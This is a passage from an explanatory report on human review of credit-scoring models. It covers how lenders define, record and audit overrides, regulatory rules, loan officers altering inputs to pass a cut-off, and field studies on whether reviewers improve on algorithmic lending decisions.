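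Laux (2023) prefers to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will be biased or mistaken. The proposals, which the EDPS paper also summarises, include justifying the system's use in advance, rotating overseers, making decisions collectively, publishing tests of how well oversight works, and letting people challenge the outcome in court. Laux accepts that these measures would not make AI systems risk-free. Publishing the test results addresses Green's objection most directly, because it would expose reviewers who catch no errors.

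Review also has value that an error count leaves out. Someone who appeals with proof that a reported missed payment never happened gives the reviewer a fact the model lacked, and the reviewer can act on it without having better judgement than the model. Green's doubts about people's ability to check algorithms apply much less here than to a reviewer who second-guesses scores using the same data as the model.

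The EDPS would keep human review but says it should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses". This appears to conflict with the international insurance supervisors and EIOPA, which both name human oversight as a measure for AI systems that insurers cannot sufficiently explain. The two positions are compatible if opacity is the model's only weakness. A lender that has shown its model to be accurate can reasonably use reviewers to handle appeals and catch bad data. But a lender that relies on reviewers to make up for a model it has not properly tested needs to know their catch rate and wrongful reversal rate before it can claim that they reduce the risk.

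## Override authority and the override record

A lender can learn whether its reviewers improve on its model only if it records every case in which they override it. To do that, it first has to define which decisions count as overrides.

### What counts as an override

An override is a person's decision to depart from a model's output in a particular case. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with a predicted default risk of 15% or more. A reviewer who approves an applicant with an 18% risk, because the applicant has £12,000 in savings that the model doesn't take into account, is making a low-side override, which means approving someone who fails the cut-off. Refusing someone who passes is a high-side override, as when a reviewer turns down an applicant with a 9% risk because the payslips look forged. These names come from scorecards, on which a high score is good, so they are confusing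 when applied to a model that predicts risk.

Several other decisions can change the result without being overrides. A data correction fixes an error in the file, such as a missed payment that never happened. If the corrected score is 13%, the lender approves the loan by following the model. A policy exception departs from one of the lender's own rules, as when a manager waives the six-month minimum in the current job for someone whose score passes. An overlay changes the model's outputs for a whole group. An appeal is a way for a customer to have a case looked at again, and it can end in a correction, an override or the same refusal.

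Corrections and overrides can be hard to tell apart. EU guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) recognise that bank staff may override a model's inputs as well as its outputs. A reviewer who replaces a stated income of £30,000 with the £34,000 shown on the payslips is correcting an error. A reviewer who enters £34,000 because the applicant expects a pay rise is overriding an input. In both cases the lender's system shows a new score and no override.

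The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which guided US bank examiners for almost three decades, sorted overrides by reason. Informational overrides use facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". Policy overrides apply a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of application. Policy overrides involve no judgement by reviewers, so a lender should count them separately. Otherwise, the overrides from a single rule could obscure the decisions reviewers make themselves.

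With an opaque model, it can be hard to tell whether an override is informational, meaning based on information the model didn't use. A reviewer might approve an applicant because of a long credit history that the model has already counted. A list of the model's inputs would prevent this mistake.

### Override rates

The OCC recommended measuring the two kinds of override against different groups. The low-side rate is the share of failing applicants (those who miss the cut-off) that the lender approves, and the high-side rate is the share of passing applicants that it refuses. If 2,000 applicants fail and the lender approves 100 of them, while 3,000 pass and it refuses 150, both rates are 5%. If the lender instead divided the 100 approvals by all 5,000 applicants, it would report a low-side rate of 2%.

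Lenders can also keep overrides out of their figures by defining a grey area. Some banks sent applicants with scores from 190 to 210 to an analyst and didn't count the decisions as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cut-off for override analysis. For a lender that refers everyone with a predicted risk between 12% and 18%, the equivalent cut-off is 12%. Approving someone at 17% would then count as a low-side override, even though the lender had intended a person to decide that case. This inflates the override rate, so it would be sensible for lenders to report referred cases separately, but leaving them out would hide most of the reviewers' work.

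No single override rate is right for every lender. BankersOnline's *Question & Answer* repeated a rumour that examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but noted that no examination procedure contained this threshold. The OCC thought the acceptable level depended on the product and on whether the model made decisions or only informed them, though it warned that excessive overrides negate the use of a model.

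The Emirati central bank (CBUAE) is stricter. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires limits on how often and by how much staff override a model, and a firm must recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially. Under a fixed limit, a reviewer who has used up the month's allowance may be the one with the strongest reason to override. A limit that triggers an investigation of the model would avoid this problem.

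### Rules that made overrides auditable

The most detailed duties apply to models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Chapter CRE36 of the Basel framework, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, requires a bank to have guidelines and processes for monitoring cases in which human judgement has overridden a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. The bank must also identify the staff responsible for approving overrides and track the results of overrides separately.

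Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), also requires banks to document the situations in which staff may override a rating, and to record each override and the person responsible for it. Banks must then analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including the results of each person's overrides. According to the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should also compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and act if the overrides have made it significantly less accurate.

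These comparisons work better for ratings than for loan approvals. If a bank's staff downgrade an existing borrower, the bank still has the loan and will see whether the borrower repays, but if they refuse a new applicant, there is no loan to analyse.

In its guidance on everyday lending in the US, the OCC similarly expected banks to set maximum override rates, report overrides by reason, and phase out any kind of override they could not show to be effective. The agency rescinded that guidance on 17 April 2026 in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new interagency guidance. The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions overlays but not overrides. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists override analysis among the detailed topics the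 agencies dropped.

A US bank could therefore stop producing override reports without departing from any express expectation in the new guidance. This would be unwise, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits discrimination, and a bank without these records would struggle to show why it approved one applicant and refused another with the same score.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision and judge it later. For the applicant with £12,000 in savings, it might look like this:

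| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Consumer credit model 4.2 |
| Inputs | Copy of all inputs at the time of scoring, and of any earlier attempts |
| Model output | 18% risk; cut-off 15%; refuse |
| Final decision | Approve £10,000 |
| Reason code | Verified savings not used by the model |
| Evidence | Bank statement showing £12,000, dated within the past month |
| People | Reviewer who proposed the override; manager who approved it |
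| Time | File opened 10:02; override approved 10:31; customer told 11:15 |
| Later outcome | Repayment status after 12, 24 and 36 months |

The lender needs the model version because a later version might have scored the same applicant at 13%, which would make the override look unnecessary. The times show whether the reviewer acted before the decision took effect. They also show whether the reviewer had time to read the file, including the bank statements, which is unlikely if they approved 40 overrides in ten minutes.

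Reason codes are useful only if they are specific. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog series from the credit-scoring company, advises lenders to eliminate codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". If 30 of the 100 low-side overrides cite verified savings and only one of those borrowers defaults, the lender has a reason to test savings as an input to the model. The lender will probably never notice this pattern if all 30 carry the code "other". The UAE's standards require both a model's developers and its validators to work out whether overrides stem from the model's weaknesses.

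In the US, a lender that refuses an applicant the model would have approved (a high-side override) also needs a specific reason it can give the customer. The model's SHAP values cannot supply that reason because they explain an approval, and "gut feeling" is unlikely to be specific enough. A lender that lets reviewers refuse such applicants on intuition may therefore be unable to write a lawful adverse action notice.

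The person who approves an override should not gain from it, so requiring two signatures achieves little if both signers have the same sales target. Under the Basel Committee's rules, someone who doesn't directly benefit from the loan must complete or approve ratings of companies, governments and banks. In the UAE, the risk management function must review business lines' overrides before they take effect.

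### What the outcomes can show

Suppose that 9 of the 100 borrowers approved by low-side override default within a year. Comparing those nine defaults with the number the model predicted for the same 100 people is more useful than comparing the 9% default rate with the 5% rate among applicants who passed the cut-off. Applicants who fail the cut-off are expected to be riskier, so their higher default rate does not by itself show that the overrides were a mistake.

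If the model gave these borrowers an average predicted risk of 20%, its predictions implied 20 defaults. Nine or fewer would occur by chance about once in 400 times, so the model almost certainly overestimated their risk. If their average predicted risk was 15%, nine or fewer would occur about one time in 18, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Even the clearer result doesn't prove that the reviewers chose well. They may have used information that the model lacked to pick the safest applicants, or the model may overestimate risk for everyone near the cut-off, in which case a random choice would have done as well. The lender can't tell from the 100 loans, because it made no loans to the other 1,900 applicants. It could check the model's accuracy among people who only just passed. If those with a predicted risk of 13% default about 13% of the time, the model is less likely to be overestimating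 risk near the cut-off. Lending to a random sample of applicants who failed would be a better test.

The reviewers may also have changed the loan terms. If they approved £5,000 when the customer had asked for £10,000, or required a guarantor, the lower default rate may partly reflect those changes.

Article 172's analysis of each person's overrides can mislead when each person has made only a few. If ten equally good reviewers each approve ten loans by override, and the true default rate is 9%, there is about a 43% chance that at least one reviewer will have three or more defaults. The lender should read that reviewer's files before drawing any conclusion, and wait for more loans before changing anyone's authority.

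The 150 high-side refusals are harder to assess because the lender will never see their outcomes, so its default figures will be the same whether or not the reviewers spotted real problems. If the applicants' average predicted risk was 10% and the model was right, about 15 would have defaulted and 135 would have repaid. With a 15% cut-off, refusing them was right on average only if at least 23 would have defaulted.

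This asymmetry gives reviewers an incentive to refuse more applicants, even though part of their job is to correct wrongful refusals. A reviewer who approves an applicant who later defaults may have to explain the decision, but nobody will ask about a good customer whom the reviewer refused.

A lender could also approve a random sample of the applicants that reviewers want to refuse, excluding suspected fraud. But it would need roughly 300 such loans to reliably tell a 10% default rate from a 15% one. A lender with 150 high-side overrides a year that approved one in five of them would need ten years to make that many. Checking the evidence behind a sample of overrides is quicker. For example, if the recorded reason was a forged payslip, a second reviewer can call the employer.

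Overrides can also distort the next version of the model. If the lender adds the 100 low-side loans to its training data without marking them, the model may learn that people with similar inputs default only 9% of the time. Reviewers picked these 100 because of savings that are not among the model's inputs, so the model will also give lower risk scores to similar applicants who have no savings.

### Changing inputs until the score passes

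A lender could avoid some of these difficulties by forbidding overrides. A large European bank did so for consumer loans, and Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied what its staff did instead in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. The bank's system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could still change the inputs and request another score.

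In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The loan officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the system returned a rating of 12, which was too high for the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the application manually and changed the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

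Berg and colleagues examined 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, which loan officers had scored a total of 442,255 times. Repeat attempts clustered where a better rating would change the decision, though many were presumably honest corrections. When the cut-off was 14, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.1 attempts and those that first scored 15 averaged 3.2. After the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.9 attempts for applications that first scored 11 and 2.8 for those that first scored 12.

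The default rates suggest that staff were more likely to be manipulating ratings than honestly correcting them. After the change, among loans that only just passed, 10.1% of those that needed more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those that needed one or two. The difference disappeared two grades further from the cut-off. The first rating an applicant received also predicted default, while the change between the first and last ratings did not. If staff had mostly been correcting errors, the later ratings should have been more informative.

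The bank's bonus scheme gave loan officers a financial incentive to behave this way. Bonuses of up to 25% of salary depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on defaults, and the bank left their targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

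This bank's override log would have been empty. Its official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. The evidence survived because one risk management system, which the risk staff rarely used and most loan officers didn't know about, archived every attempt. Covering altered inputs is therefore one of the most useful parts of the Basel Committee's rule, but it only works if the bank keeps the original values.

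An opaque model offers little protection against this kind of manipulation, because a loan officer can try another figure and see what happens without understanding 200 trees. Explanations can even make manipulation easier. A screen showing that the loan would pass with lower card balances helps staff advise a customer, but it also shows a dishonest employee which number to change. A lender can reduce the risk by requiring a document for every change after the first score, and by having someone with no sales target check changes that move an applicant past the cut-off. Reductions in recorded debts and costs deserve the closest attention, because Berg and colleagues found that they predicted defaults. Debts and costs are easy to leave out, whereas extra income needs a payslip.

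### Warnings and blocks

The opposite design gives staff a warning and lets them carry on. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without having to scroll through them all, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of about £62 million in 2024. One of the failings was the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order.

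A lender designing an override screen faces the same choice between a block and a warning, although the trader's mistake was in what was typed rather than in a model's output. A block is best where no legitimate exception exists. No reviewer needs to approve a £10 million personal loan or use a withdrawn model version. A warning is better where the reviewer may know something that the system doesn't, as with the applicant's savings. Blocking that override would remove the main benefit of having a reviewer and might encourage staff to edit the inputs.

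Blocks can also enforce the procedure while leaving the decision to the reviewer. The system can stop people from saving an override that has no reason code or evidence, and from approving their own proposals.

### Uneven overrides

Discretion can also produce discrimination, even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose the 2,000 applicants who fail the cut-off include 1,500 from one ethnic group and 500 from another, and 90 of the 100 low-side overrides go to the larger group. Overrides then go to 6% of the larger group and 2% of the smaller one. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because people in the larger group may have scored closer to the cut-off or been more likely to have savings.

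Under the OCC's 1997 guidance, examiners could compare applicants approved by override with refused minority applicants who had similar scores, and ask whether the refused applicants were equally well qualified. They could also compare minority applicants refused by override with approved applicants who had similar scores.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each application through an automated system that recommends whether to approve it. These systems cannot use race or close proxies such as postcode, and lenders don't have to follow their recommendations. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, about 9 percentage points more than White applicants. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points.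 After the researchers also accounted for credit score, debts, income, the lender and other factors, the gap with White applicants was 2 points for Black applicants, 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants.

Overrides favoured White applicants. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants the system had recommended and to approve White applicants it had not recommended.

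However, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that discrimination plays a smaller role in refusals than earlier research suggested. A study of lending in the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. The automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White ones who looked identical in the data. Since these systems are not given applicants' race, they must have been using information missing from the data, such as cash reserves. Underwriters could have been responding to the same information. Among the 100 largest lenders, the gaps were also widest at those strict with White applicants and close to zero at the least strict.

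This explanation is more convincing for Black applicants than for the other groups. The systems recommended Hispanic and Asian applicants about as often as White applicants who looked the same in the data, so the factors the systems consider cannot explain much of the remaining gap for these two groups. Lenders may have had other legitimate reasons, or they may have treated the groups differently.

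Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that some lenders may have given minority applicants less help with the paperwork. An ordinary override record would miss this. If the model recommends refusing two applicants with the same score, and a reviewer asks only one of them for a savings statement and then approves that loan, the record shows a well-documented override for that applicant and nothing for the other. To detect this, a lender has to record document requests on every reviewed file, including those where the reviewer followed the model.

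## Whether reviewers improve on the model: evidence from lending

A lender's override records can't show how its loans would have turned out if nobody had reviewed them. Researchers have therefore run experiments with real lenders, or estimated what a lender would have earned if staff had not changed the model's recommendations. The largest experiment compared human underwriters with full automation.

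### People against an algorithm

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. The lender introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to either the system or an underwriter. The roughly 2 million applications assigned this way led to about 140,000 loans.

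The algorithm's loans had a profitability 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% on human-underwritten loans, an improvement of 10.2%. They were also 1.6 points (6.8%) less likely to default, which implies a default rate of about 22% rather than 23.5%. Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 points higher on average. But higher rates make loans harder to repay, so they can't explain why fewer borrowers defaulted.

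Jansen and colleagues found that the algorithm's lead over underwriters was larger for loans whose outcome was harder to predict. One might expect experienced underwriters to do best on these loans, because they can look beyond the standard figures. Among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the algorithm's profitability was 4.2 points higher than the underwriters', compared with 1.8 points for other borrowers.

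The algorithm's advantage over underwriters was even larger where underwriters had a reason to be lenient. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers seeking more than 125% of the car's value. It also competed with other lenders for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business could offer a risky borrower a good rate on a loan just under that threshold. Among loans just below 125%, the algorithm's were 8 points less likely to default within 36 months than the underwriters', and their profitability was 7.5 points higher.

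The assignment was random, but a loan was made only if the dealer accepted the offer, so the two groups of borrowers could have differed. Adjusting for recorded differences slightly widens the gap in defaults, to 2.1 points, so those differences don't explain the result. The algorithm's advantage may also depend on economic conditions. Khoei argues that human underwriters can adapt to a sudden shock faster than an automated system, which takes time to recalibrate.

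These underwriters made their own decisions rather than reviewing the algorithm's. The experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's point that firms ask people to check systems that outperform them, but it can't show whether the checking helps. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm can still improve on its decisions by using information it lacks.

### A slider for the credit line

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders can adjust a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They all used the Credit2B platform, where a neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time. The lenders saw the resulting score and a recommended credit line.

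In November 2018 the platform gave a random half of the lenders a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and lenders could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half still saw a fixed number.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. The share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group, although the shift should have led to more late payments if the scores were right.

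All of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. The model may already have captured what lenders could learn about these customers online. Costello and colleagues call the private companies without social media "opaque" because little public information exists about them, which is a different sense of the word from a model that is hard to understand.

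The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers competed for. Orders grew by 68% more among lenders with the slider, so lenders may have accepted the risk of worse payment to win business. The model was trained to predict late payment, but the people using it also cared about sales.

The control group did not always follow the model. Some lenders could depart from its recommendations even before the experiment, and across the sample the amount lent differed from the recommended credit line by an average of 62%. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and the benefit of allowing some discretion rather than none could be larger or smaller than the effect measured here. The follow-up lasted only two months. The researchers didn't register their subgroups in advance, so the finding about social media is less secure than the overall result. They had to infer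 how lenders used the slider from the amounts lent, because the platform didn't save the adjustments.

### A few well-aimed disagreements

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

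The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right. Co-author Tian Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. They mostly approved good applicants whom it would have rejected, without significantly increasing the number of defaults.

Frequent disagreement made decisions worse, as the break-even condition would predict for such an accurate algorithm. The best overrides came when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when it recommended refusal but highlighted factors that mostly seemed to favour the applicant. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose the right cases to override. Evaluators disagreed more often when their way of judging applications differed more from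 the algorithm's, but this did not improve the results.

### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small business owners and has tried three ways of making lending decisions. Loan officers decided alone until 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risks by charging more. It also wanted to reach clients for whom soft information matters more, meaning information that is hard to quantify, such as whether a borrower's children would help repay a loan.

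The model uses boosted trees and more than 20,000 variables. For each applicant, it recommends approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The loans earned an average profit of CNY 13,153, 8.6% more than the estimated CNY 12,109 under the model's recommendations. Yet the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans, and their worst changes lost more than their best ones earned. After the researchers capped extreme values, the effects of their changes ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount lent to a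 gain of 11.4%.

The officers raised profit mainly by lending more. On average, they approved 27% more credit than the model recommended, for longer terms and at lower interest rates. Average profit was about 9.5% of average approved credit for the model and about 8.1% for the officers. Their extra lending was worthwhile only if the company had no better use for the money.

### What the model would have earned

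The CNY 12,109 is an estimate, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had followed the model. One loan in the paper shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions. The model recommended a credit limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest. The officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, and the client borrowed CNY 100,000, which earned the company CNY 5,933.

Chen and colleagues assume that a client with half the limit would borrow half as much. On that assumption, this client would have borrowed CNY 50,000 under the model's terms and the company would have earned CNY 3,491, so the officer gets credit for an extra CNY 2,442. But the model's limit would have allowed the client to borrow the full CNY 100,000. The company would then have earned about CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it CNY 1,049.

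Chen and colleagues support their assumption by showing that clients with higher limits borrow more, by about CNY 0.90 for each extra yuan of limit. However, officers talk to clients before setting the limit, and may give higher limits to those who already plan to borrow more. When the researchers assume that clients would borrow the same amount, up to the model's limit, only two of the five measures of soft information still have a significant benefit, while all three signs of poor incentives remain harmful. The evidence that poor incentives make overrides worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information improves them.

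They also assume that a client who defaulted under the officer's terms would have defaulted under the model's. In a 2026 discussion of the paper, Miao Liu identifies this as its most troubling assumption. A client might be able to repay CNY 100,000 but not CNY 200,000. If an officer approves the larger loan and the client defaults, the calculation treats the smaller loan as a default too, which hides much of the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues get similar results from the 15,513 loans that didn't default, but this test excludes the defaults that concern Liu. Liu suggests estimating how the risk of late payment varies with the loan's amount, rate and term, then using that estimate to predict what would have happened under the model's terms.

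For the 61% of loans that the model would have rejected, the researchers also assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. They are therefore comparing the officer's decision with a guess about a different borrower for most of the sample.

The data also include only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. If an officer wrongly turned down someone the model had approved, the mistake doesn't appear in them. The company told the researchers that this rarely happens. Liu would consider the problem small if it affected fewer than 5% of the applications the model approved, but serious at 20% to 30%.

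Leaving out rejected applicants can also make soft information look more useful than it is. Officers may need to hear something reassuring before they approve someone the model rejected, so their comments partly reflect whom they chose to approve. Liu thinks the bias probably runs the other way for incentives, which would mean the study understates the harm.

Few of the company's borrowers fail to repay the principal in the end, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives. A bank in a country with stronger protections for debtors could lose much more from the same generous decisions.

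### Soft information, incentives and fatigue

The differences between loans are more informative than the average, because an error in estimated profit that affects all loans alike distorts the differences less. The table shows how much more or less value officers added in certain circumstances, as a percentage of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
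| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Employee who took the application worked in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer had fallen behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
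| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

On a CNY 100,000 loan, family support is associated with an extra CNY 460 and a shared home province with a loss of CNY 1,000. These effects are large compared with the average gain of 0.21%. But all the circumstances Chen and colleagues measured explain only about 3% of the variation between loans, so a lender couldn't use them to predict which individual overrides will be good.

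The company created some of the pressure itself by installing a large screen that showed officers how many loans their colleagues had approved so far. Officers who had fallen behind made worse changes to the model's recommendations, presumably because they were trying to catch up.

On 1 July 2024, the company began to judge officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted, with equal weight on each. Before that, it had no formal policy on loan quality. After the change, shared home provinces and remote offices had much less of a harmful effect, and information about family support became more useful. This is consistent with officers checking favourable stories more carefully. However, the company separated its loan department from its sales operation at about the same time, and the study has no comparison group, so the new policy may not explain all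 of the improvement.

The new policy also had drawbacks: officers did worse when they fell behind their colleagues, and the effect of peak hours went from zero to a loss of 0.60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers found decisions more tiring once quality counted. They define peak hours as 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., when officers approve the most loans, so hurry could also explain the result. Either way, a lender that rewards careful review also has to give reviewers enough time for it.

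The researchers interpret the poor results for borrowers with other loans as algorithm aversion, because officers should have known that the model was better at these complicated cases. But the officers may have been bad at judging them, as the car lender's underwriters were. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu, which found that loan officers use fewer pieces of information than a model, combine them in simpler ways and give too much weight to whatever stands out.

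### Changes to interest rates

A reviewer can also change the price of a loan. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a poster at the machine learning conference ICML, studies LendingClub, a US platform on which an algorithm set borrowers' interest rates. The platform randomly picked some borrowers for a person to verify, even when their applications didn't require it. The study uses data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

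Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. The reviewers may have spotted risky borrowers, or the higher rates may have made the loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate the two explanations, and concluded that most of the effect came from spotting risk.

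They argue that the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and read it differently. If so, reviewers can help even without private information. But verification may also have turned up facts missing from the data, such as a payslip that didn't match the stated income. The platform also verified some borrowers because their applications required it. If the data don't fully record why, verified borrowers may have been riskier from the start.

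Better prediction doesn't guarantee better prices either. Woo and colleagues think reviewers also raised rates as a precaution, for example because they were unsure about the algorithm's recommendation. A borrower who pays an unnecessary extra 2 points and repays on time still counts as a success in the default figures.

### Advice that customers trust more

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured how customers of a large European savings bank respond when a person is involved in investment advice. Some customers received advice from an AI system alone. Others received it from a human banker who worked with the system and had the final say.

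The bankers did not make the advice worse, and customers were considerably more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of the journal issue in which the study appeared, this left customers better off. They followed the advice because they responded to its emotional appeal and trusted it more, not because they thought the banker had improved it.

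This helps customers only if the advice is good. If the model had a fault that the banker couldn't see, the banker's involvement would lead more people to act on bad advice. This is a commercial version of Green's worry that human oversight makes people more willing to accept an algorithm without improving it.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers seem to help most when they know something the model doesn't. The suppliers improved on the neural network only for customers with little public information. A similar pattern appears outside lending. The journal editors describe an experiment at a US car-parts chain in which letting staff adjust the forecasts behind an ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92%. The gains were greatest for items with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

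Reviewers with private information may still fail to improve on the model, because people often use such information badly. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, also in the special issue, people tended to make a fixed compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything useful. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 18% risk of default and the reviewer's own estimate is 10%. A reviewer who always splits the difference arrives at 14% and approves the loan under a 15% cut-off. The reviewer should probably go below 14% if the 10% reflects savings that the model can't see, but should stay close to 18% if it reflects only a favourable impression.

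Incentives explain some of the other differences. The car lender's underwriters wanted to win business and the Chinese officers wanted to keep up with their colleagues, and both made costly decisions as a result. Paying people for accuracy may help, but how it affects their use of a model is uncertain. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in the same issue, people who estimated Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance. The Chinese officers seem to have done the opposite. After loan quality began to count in their evaluations, their changes did more damage in the complicated cases where the model had the advantage. One officer told the researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, the officers had better judgement than the model. Someone who believes that would not expect to avoid defaults by deferring to the model.

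The studies also measure different things. Costello and colleagues measured late payment, and would have reached a more negative conclusion if they had studied only the customers that suppliers competed for. Chen and colleagues used profit, which rises when an officer lends more, as long as most clients repay. Neither measure shows whether each decision was right given a complete file. A lender can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate or wrongful reversal rate from any of these results.

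Research from other fields is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and the combination tended to fall short when the AI alone was better than the people alone. That situation is more relevant to lending, because the car lender's algorithm beat its underwriters.

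The lending results could be better than this average because loan officers and suppliers can gather their own information, while people in laboratory tasks often have only what the algorithm already has. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. In its experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. This suggests that a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score will probably perform more like the people in the meta-analysis than like the suppliers with the slider. However, the lending studies are few, and their designs vary too much to average their results in the same way.

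### Credit risk and opacity

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether people can improve credit decisions, and very little concerns opacity. Still, reviewers evidently don't have to understand a model to add something it lacks. The suppliers improved on a neural network without seeing how it worked, and the Chinese officers added information to the output of a boosted-tree model that nobody could fully follow.

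But the reviewers would have been just as useful alongside a simple scorecard, which doesn't include a family's willingness to help with repayments either. Adding such information is a good reason to employ reviewers, but it doesn't compensate for opacity, because it leaves in place the faults that an explanation might have revealed. An officer who learns that the borrower's son will help with repayments may make a better decision about that borrower, but won't discover that the model underestimates the risk of everyone with large variable-rate debts.

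A lender could test whether reviewers can make up for a missing explanation by giving them old applications scored by a model with a known fault of this kind. One group would see the file and the score, a second would also see an explanation, and a third would use an interpretable model with the same fault. The lender would then count how many faulty decisions each group corrected and how many sound ones it reversed. None of these lending studies ran such a test.

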